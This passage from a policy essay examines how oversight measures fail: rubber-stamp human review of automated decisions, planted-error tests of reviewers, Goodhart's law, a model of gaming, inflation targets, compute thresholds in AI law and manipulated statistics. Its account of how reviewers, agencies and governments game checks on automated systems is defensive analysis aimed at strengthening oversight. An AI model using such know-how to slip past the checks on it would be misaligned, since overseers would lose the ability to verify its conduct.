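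These are good reasons to keep the rules, but they all assume that the review is real. If a doctor can satisfy a rule in 1.2 seconds, the insurer hardly depends on doctors, and patients get a false impression of who decided. Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms either. He proposes that a government agency be required to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and that the public be able to review and reject the plan. To provide that evidence, the agency would need to measure how well its reviewers do.

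### What an approval rate hides

Suppose an agency's AI system recommends accepting or refusing 10,000 applications, and a person must approve each decision. The system gets 400 recommendations wrong. The reviewers overturn 60 of the wrong recommendations and 40 that were right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with human approval | 10,000 / 10,000 | 100% |
| Override rate | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
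| Share of errors caught | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Wrong decisions without review | 400 / 10,000 | 4.0% |
| Wrong decisions after review | (340 + 40) / 10,000 | 3.8% |

The reviewers clearly have some skill, since only about four of 100 cases picked at random would have been wrong. But they also made 40 correct decisions wrong, so their work reduced the number of wrong decisions by just 20. At three minutes per case, the review would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each wrong decision avoided. Most human-review laws require only the 100% figure, which doesn't measure any of this.

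The easiest check is how long reviewers spend on each case, because the software can record it. A very short time is good evidence that nobody reviewed the file, but a long time doesn't show that anyone did. Averages can also mislead, so an agency should publish the share of cases that took less than, say, ten seconds. If reviewers spend two seconds on 9,500 cases and ten minutes on the other 500, the average is 32 seconds, which describes none of the cases.

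**The override rate** is almost as easy to measure but, like the departure rate for housing support, it doesn't show whether reviewers are doing their job. The GDPR guidance treats nearly constant agreement with a system as a warning sign. Green objects that more overrides don't help if most of them are mistakes, and that an agency that needs many overrides should fix the system or stop using it.

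Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. An outside tester adds cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' ordinary work, counts how many they catch, and removes the cases before they affect anyone. Airports do something similar by projecting images of guns and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. If the tester plants 200 errors and the reviewers catch 30, their catch rate in the test is 15%. With a sample of this size, their true catch rate is probably between about 11% and 21%.

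The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors there are, which the agency would not normally know. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed the method in the 1970s for finding bugs in programs:

total real errors = real errors caught × (errors planted / planted errors caught)

In the example, this gives 60 × (200 / 30), or 400. The estimate is right only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, both the reviewers and the system will look more accurate than they are.

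The tester should include correct decisions as well as planted errors, because a reviewer who overturned everything would pass a test that contained only errors.

### How each measure could be gamed

Reviewers could get around a legal minimum viewing time by opening a file and reading their email until the time ran out, but the rule might still do some good. A minimum of one minute per file would have raised Cigna's 100 hours of review to 5,000, or about 15 doctors working full-time for two months. Even if none of them read anything, denying small claims would have become much less profitable. Without a minimum, employers may push reviewers to work faster. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

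An override quota would be worse. Suppose the agency in the example must raise its override rate from 1% to 5%, and its reviewers overturn another 400 decisions at random. About 14 of those decisions would have been wrong and 386 correct. The total number of wrong decisions would rise from 380 to about 752, which is more than the agency would make without human review. The share of errors caught would still rise, from 15% to about 18%, which is another reason to test reviewers on correct decisions as well. Reviewers could also meet a quota selectively. An insurer's staff could overturn only approvals, which would save the company money and look like independent judgement.

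Planted cases are harder to game, but reviewers can learn to recognise them. Invented applicants may have no earlier records, or may all arrive on the first Monday of the month. Old cases in which an appeal found the decision wrong, such as van Terheyden's blood test, would be less obvious if the names and dates were changed.

An agency that tests its own reviewers might prefer to plant errors that are easy to spot, or to plant many of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An agency that planted errors in half of its test cases could therefore report a much better result than its reviewers achieve in ordinary work. Planted errors should be rare, and someone other than the agency should choose them.

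### What planted errors don't test

A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such tests mostly cover failures somebody has already thought of. They also leave out institutional reasons oversight fails, such as fear of liability and slow responses when reviewers correctly identify errors.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the system misreads a new kind of payslip. She corrects the case in front of her and reports the fault, but the agency takes 35 weeks to repair it. If the system wrongly refuses 50 people a week in the meantime, it will refuse 1,750 in total. The reviewers' test results could stay excellent because none of the planted cases includes the new payslip. Something similar but much worse happened at the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that came from its faulty accounting software. Many of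 them had told the Post Office that the figures were wrong. An agency should therefore also report how long it takes to fix a known fault and how many earlier decisions it reopens.

Reviewers' fear of overruling the system is harder to measure. They can blame the system if they approve a bad recommendation, but only themselves if they overrule a good one. Planting errors would show that fearful reviewers overturn few of them, but not why, so the agency might send them on training they don't need. To find out, the tester could ask reviewers in confidence which recommendations they had thought were wrong. If they overturned 30 of 200 planted errors but privately recognised 90, they had approved 60 recommendations that they thought were wrong.

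## Why some measures survive being acted on and others do not

The four-hour target shortened waits in English hospitals and probably saved lives, even though hospitals gamed it. California's rule that a doctor must decide on insurance denials seems to have achieved much less at Cigna, if the company's doctors worked as ProPublica described. The difference is probably that a doctor could satisfy the rule in about a second without looking at anything, while the most practical way to get thousands of patients out of A&E on time was often to treat them sooner. Pressure alone can't explain the difference, because hospital managers and insurers both had strong reasons to meet their requirements.

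### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal. It describes a "regulator" who wants to achieve the goal but can see only the proxy.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, whoever scores highest was probably lucky as well as good. The A&E department with the shortest waits in the one week of March 2003 that counted, for example, was probably less outstanding over the whole year. If performance and error both follow a bell curve,

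expected true lead = measured lead × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of true performance and *E* the variance of the error. With a standard deviation of 4 points for performance and 2 for error, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is probably about 8 points better than average. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, and it affects every proxy that contains any error.

*Extremal* failure happens when a measure reaches values far outside the range in which people first linked it to the goal. A turnout of 75% instead of 60% may well mean that citizens are more engaged, but North Korea's 99.99% is evidence of coercion.

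*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing whatever connects it to the goal. A government that paid a million people to do useless work would raise the labour share without giving them any influence, because workers' influence depends on somebody needing their work.

*Adversarial* failure involves people whose aims differ from the regulator's, such as the hospital managers who kept patients in ambulances until A&E could see them within four hours. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. In a popular story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In other cases people already want something else, and exploit their knowledge of which measure the regulator will use.

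These failures need different remedies. Measuring for a year instead of a week reduces the role of luck, and a trial in a few towns may reveal that raising the measure doesn't help anyone. Neither helps much against an adversary, who can behave well during the trial. The scheme also assumes that the regulator sincerely wants to reach the goal. If a government prefers less human influence, the public takes the regulator's place and the government becomes the adversary, but the government still runs the measurement.

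### A small model of gaming

Economists have studied the adversarial case most closely. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. In this account, most jobs combine several tasks, and rewarding one draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity, writing and speaking, which the tests don't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, and that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

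The following model is an illustration in the same spirit. It is much simpler than theirs, and its numbers are invented. An agency can do real work, *a*, or show work, *s*, which improves its figures but damages what the figures are supposed to measure:

measure = *a* + *ks*

goal = *a* − *cs*

Here *k* is how much a unit of show work raises the measure, and *c* is how much harm it does. The stakes, *b*, are the agency's reward per point of the measure. The agency also has some motivation of its own, *m*, to do real work. Its effort costs it (*a*² + *s*²)/2, so each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the last. It therefore chooses *a* and *s* to maximise

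*b*(*a* + *ks*) + *ma* − (*a*² + *s*²)/2

The solution is *a* = *b* + *m* and *s* = *bk*. Substituting these into the goal gives

goal = *m* + *b*(1 − *ck*)

Higher stakes therefore help only if *ck* is below 1. The table shows what happens with *m* = 1 and *k* = 2 when the stakes rise from 0 to 2:

| | No stakes | Stakes of 2, mild harm (*c* = 0.25) | Stakes of 2, serious harm (*c* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
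| Real work | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Show work | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Measure | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Goal | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The measure rises to 11 in both cases. A minister who saw only the measure could not tell whether the policy had doubled or eliminated what it was meant to increase.

Even when the policy works, the measure greatly overstates its success, rising by 10 points while the goal rises by 1. Only 2 of those 10 points come from real work. In general, real work accounts for 1/(1 + *k*²) of the rise, which is 20% when *k* is 2 and 80% when *k* is 0.5. A measure therefore stays informative if show work does little to raise it, whether or not that work is harmful.

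This helps explain why the cases turned out differently. In *Doing Business*, a government could gain many places by changing rules for an imaginary firm in one or two cities, so *k* was high. But *c* was probably low, because a shorter form rarely hurt anyone, and ranks improved much more than business did. For A&E waits, hospitals had some easy tricks but also many useful ways to speed up care. The same system of targets did serious harm at the eye clinic, where the trick was to delay follow-up appointments. Human sign-off has an extremely high *k*, because a signature takes almost no effort and satisfies the whole requirement. Its *c* depends on how much people trust a bad decision because a doctor signed it.

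Nobody has measured *k* or *c* in any of these cases, and one could explain almost any outcome by choosing their values afterwards. The model is more useful before a government sets a target, when officials can use it to ask what the easiest way to raise the figure would be and whom it would hurt. Manheim (2023) recommends such an exercise in *Building less-flawed metrics* and calls it "pre-gaming".

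The model also treats *m* as fixed, although people who care about their work may care less once a manager pays them by the point. If the stakes in the mild case reduced *m* from 1 to 0, the goal would end up at 1, where it started. The model also leaves out luck. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) judges performance measures by risk as well as distortion, since a reward that depends on things the agency can't control is a poor reason to work harder.

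### Why inflation targets held up better

Goodhart himself helped to design one of the most successful targets in economic policy. In March 1987 the board of New Zealand's central bank had a six-page paper from him on how to reform the bank. He suggested that the bank choose its own inflation target and pay senior staff partly in options that would pay out if they met it, according to Croaking Cassandra's *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform* (2019), a post by a former manager at the bank. The 1989 law adopted neither idea. It had the finance minister and the governor agree on a public target. The governor could lose his job for missing the target, but his pay never depended on it. Goodhart still defended the law before a parliamentary committee.

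New Zealand's inflation had been around 10% to 15% a year since the early 1970s. The first target was 0% to 2%. Inflation was in that range by 1991 and stayed there until June 1995, when bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices and inflation reached 2.2% (McDermott and Williams, 2018, *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*).

This went better than the money targets of the 1970s partly because the bank targeted what it wanted to control. The quantity of money mattered only because it had moved with prices and incomes, and that relationship broke down. The Back of Mind blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart's law applies only to such indirect measures. If a vaccination programme has a target for smallpox cases, the number of cases is still a good measure of smallpox.

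A reader replied that officials can only count the cases they detect, and could reduce the count by testing less. This strong objection also applies to prices, because a consumer price index depends on which goods statisticians include and how they adjust for quality. The reader concluded that a central bank with an inflation target should not compile the index. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand takes its price data from a separate agency, Statistics New Zealand. The bank can bring inflation down by raising interest rates, but it has hardly any way to improve the figure without changing inflation itself, so its *k* is close to zero.

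From December 1990 the agreements allowed for shocks outside the bank's control, and the bank itself calculated how much of each deviation from the target they explained. McDermott and Williams, who worked at the bank, say that deciding what to exclude became increasingly difficult. The arrangement also exposed the bank to the accusation that it could manipulate the result, although few people made it. Later agreements set a medium-term target, which reduced the need for these calculations.

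Successive governments also revised the target when it caused problems elsewhere in the economy. The bank found that it could probably keep inflation within such a narrow range only by making the rest of the economy more volatile. The range became 0% to 3% in 1996 and 1% to 3% in 2002. A government that can change the target can also make it easier to meet, but in New Zealand it had to do so in a published agreement.

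The effect of inflation targets on inflation is less clear. Claudio Borio, then a senior economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, concludes in *Whither inflation targeting as a global monetary standard* that the approach "has done its job". But Bhalla and colleagues, in *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, think it has received more credit for the decades of low inflation before 2021 than the evidence supports. Imam and Poghosyan (2025) report in *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* that, after the 2022 surge, inflation fell about as much in countries without such targets as in countries with them.

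These doubts are about the policy's effect on prices, and give no reason to think that New Zealand's index stopped measuring prices because the bank had a target for it. The index can still become less accurate through neglect. *The basket of goods and services Statistics NZ uses to measure inflation*, from interest.co.nz, reported that Statistics New Zealand missed its 2023 review of the basket after the household survey behind it was suspended, and that the central bank worried the index had become inaccurate.

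No measure of human influence can be checked against everyday experience the way a price index can. Shoppers notice when official inflation is far from the price rises they see, but citizens can't tell from daily life whether parliament would have passed a different law if voters had wanted one. Most indicators of human influence are therefore more like the quantity of money than like inflation.

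### Training compute and the drift of legal proxies

A proxy can also fail when nobody games it, because circumstances change. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. In the 1990s, for instance, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit from 195 million operations in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap computers to exceed any limit, but the government kept this type of rule until 2006.

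Some AI laws have a similar weakness. They use *training compute*, the number of calculations that went into training a model, as a proxy for how dangerous it might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk", and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training. A law with a threshold between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

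This was one estimate about one pair of models, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next model to use more compute again. But compute gets cheaper and developers learn to do more with less of it, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The EU's law partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

Companies can also exploit such a line. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there until the US government banned those exports too a year later.

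Measures of human influence could drift in the same way. Suppose a law limits the share of ministries' text that AI may write. While ministries use AI mainly for drafting, that share might be a fair proxy for who makes policy. If they later used AI to choose between policies and had people write up the choice, they would still comply with the law, but it would no longer protect human influence over policy.

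### Safeguards when the user of the measure is honest

Most proposed safeguards make show work less rewarding by lowering *k* or *b*. One way is not to tell the agency exactly what will count. A health ministry could announce that waiting times matter but keep secret which weeks it will check. Manheim warns that people gradually work out a secret measure from the rewards they receive, so it is best to use it once and then replace it, as schools do with exam questions.

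Randomisation has a similar effect. Suppose an agency can raise each of two measures with a different trick, and the government tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which measure counts. If the same staff must work on both tricks, each hour they spend on one has a 50% chance of being wasted, which is equivalent to halving *k*. In the harmful case above, *k* would fall from 2 to 1 and the goal would end at 1.5 instead of 0. The agency may still feel cheated if it did well on the measure that was not chosen.

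The government could also choose its criteria after seeing what everyone did, and ignore any measure that people had obviously gamed. But it could then choose criteria that reward its friends. Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures in advance and having somebody with no stake in the result decide only which to drop or reweight.

Using several measures helps if a trick that improves one makes another worse. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) calls for measures that limit one another in this way. A benefits agency might report how fast it answers challenges to automated decisions and how many of its answers a tribunal later reverses. If officials rushed, the first figure would improve and the second would probably get worse. Extra measures add little if the same trick improves all of them. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects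 to get a fuller picture, which doesn't help if pupils cheat on every test.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. In a benefits agency, one team could pay undisputed claims and earn a bonus for speed, while another reviewed the AI system's refusals on a fixed salary. The agency would have to stop the first team from handing the second every claim that looked slow.

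Lowering the stakes is often the simplest safeguard. An agency can respond to a poor figure with an inquiry instead of a penalty, as with the departure rate for housing support. Fixed limits are another common way to reduce the pressure, since nobody gains by exceeding them, but people may treat the limit as a target. Manheim reports that when regulators capped the working hours of flight crews and required airlines to log them, airlines tried to bring their crews as close to the cap as possible. Likewise, a ministry that used AI to draft a tenth of its bills might raise that share toward half if the law set half as the maximum.

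Even good measures become less reliable over time, so somebody has to check them. Gasser and colleagues propose standing reviews that look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or improvements that don't appear in real outcomes. The gap between hospitals' own figures and patients' answers about A&E waits would have been such a sign. Gasser and colleagues also propose *sunset clauses*, under which a measure expires unless someone shows that it still works. These are proposals for overseeing AI systems, and they don't report any trial of the full package. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the measure lapses if nobody does the review.

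### What American school tests show about audit measures

The best-known evidence for audit measures comes from American schools. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward or penalise schools based on their results on a new state test. Pupils in a sample of schools also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for teachers or schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results on the two tests in a 1998 study for the research institute RAND.

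Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but reading scores on the federal test did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains on the state test were about four times as large. The federal mathematics gains were similar to those in other states, so it isn't clear that Kentucky's rewards produced them.

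Some of the difference could be innocent, because no two tests cover exactly the same material. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count, but this is a weak explanation for the missing improvement, because the federal test had never counted and low effort would have reduced its scores in every year. Kentucky had based its test partly on the federal test's framework, so if pupils had become so much better at reading, the federal scores should have shown at least some of the improvement.

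In Texas, checking the state's high-stakes test against a federal test changed a conclusion about fairness. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), by a RAND team led by Stephen Klein, reported that the score gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils was shrinking quickly on the state test but had grown slightly on the federal one.

Teachers can produce such results without cheating by concentrating on the topics and question formats that the state test uses, which leaves less time for everything else. Some do cheat, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her pupils answers to a state test.

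The federal test is a good audit measure because it tests only a sample of pupils, so most teachers have little reason to prepare for it, and because no school gains from a high score. It would probably stop being a good one if Congress started paying schools according to their scores. The test's independence from the states matters just as much. Kentucky's officials wanted to show that their reforms worked, but they could not rewrite a federal test. A national government has no higher authority to measure its results independently, unless it lets foreign or international organisations do so.

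### When the government gains from the distortion

Argentina had the same kind of price index as New Zealand, but its government interfered with the statistics office, INDEC, from 2007. Official inflation that year was 8.5%, while Goldman Sachs estimated 16% to 20% from tax receipts and supermarket sales, according to LatinFinance's *Argentina’s INDEC Under Fire Again*. Some government bonds paid more when the official index rose, so a low figure saved the government money and also spared it embarrassment.

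None of the more sophisticated safeguards would have stopped INDEC from manipulating its inflation figures. If it had kept its basket of goods secret, or chosen it at random in private, outsiders would have found the manipulation harder to detect. If it could have chosen its criteria after seeing the prices, it could have manipulated the figures without breaking any rules.

The distortion became obvious because other people could collect prices too. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries to calculate inflation from October 2007 to March 2011. The results were close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina online inflation was nearly three times the official rate. The website Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation") published price indices for food and drink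 using the methods INDEC had followed before the interference, so the government would have had difficulty dismissing the method as foreign or unsuitable.

The government then pressured private forecasters, accusing them of confusing the public for profit. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reported that one firm stopped publishing its estimates because of what it called "unjust persecution". In 2011 opposition members of Congress began publishing an average of private estimates every month, because parliamentary immunity protected them from the fines forecasters faced.

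In terms of the model, a government that controls the data can make *k* as large as it likes. If *k* rose from 2 to 5 in the mild case, *ck* would be 1.25. The measure would then rise from 11 to 53, while the goal fell from 2 to 0.5. Independent producers reduce *k* because the government can't edit their figures, and open data make it easier for outsiders to see what the government did to its own. A safeguard can therefore work well against a dishonest agency and badly against a dishonest government:

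| Safeguard | If an agency or company is gaming | If the government gains from the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Secret measures | The agency can't prepare for them | Nobody outside can check them |
| Random choice of measure | Tricks pay off less often | The government can draw again until it likes the result, unless the draw is public |
| Criteria chosen afterwards | The government can ignore gamed measures | It can ignore embarrassing ones |
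| Several measures | A trick may improve one and worsen another | It can edit all the ones it produces |
| Sunset clauses | Worn-out measures lapse | Accurate but unwelcome ones lapse too |
| Standing reviews | Reviewers notice when a measure stops working | It can appoint friendly reviewers |
| Audit measures | They show which gains are real | They work only if someone else runs and publishes them |
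| Independent producers | The agency can't edit the figures | Nor can the government, but it can threaten or close them |
| Open data | The agency can learn what to game | Outsiders can repeat the calculation |

Secrecy and openness conflict most sharply. Publishing in advance the cases planted to test human reviewers would make the test worthless, but keeping them secret permanently would let a government plant only easy ones and announce an excellent result. An outside tester could resolve much of this conflict by keeping the cases secret during the test and publishing them afterwards, along with the reviewers' answers. The tester could also leave a sealed copy with a court beforehand to prove that nobody swapped the cases after seeing the results.

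Randomisation can also be public. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities' spending to audit, so here too one level of government was checking another. Local officials could not predict whether auditors would come, and anyone could see that the draw was fair. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that an audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by about 8%.

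Sunset clauses need a similar adjustment, because a government that dislikes a measure could let it expire and promise a better one. The law could keep the old measure in force until an independent body approves a replacement, and require both to run together for a few years. Otherwise a fall in human influence could go unnoticed because the old and new figures might not be comparable.

Independent producers are the most valuable safeguard against a dishonest government, but they need access to information the government can't hide. Cavallo needed only supermarket websites. Researchers can similarly collect bills, parliamentary votes and published court rulings, and interview people who have dealt with an agency. But usually only the government's own records show how long an official spent on a file, or what an AI system recommended before a minister made a decision. A law could require agencies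 to deposit copies of these records with a court or a university as they create them, with personal details removed. A later government could repeal the law, but only openly, and it could not easily alter the copies already deposited.
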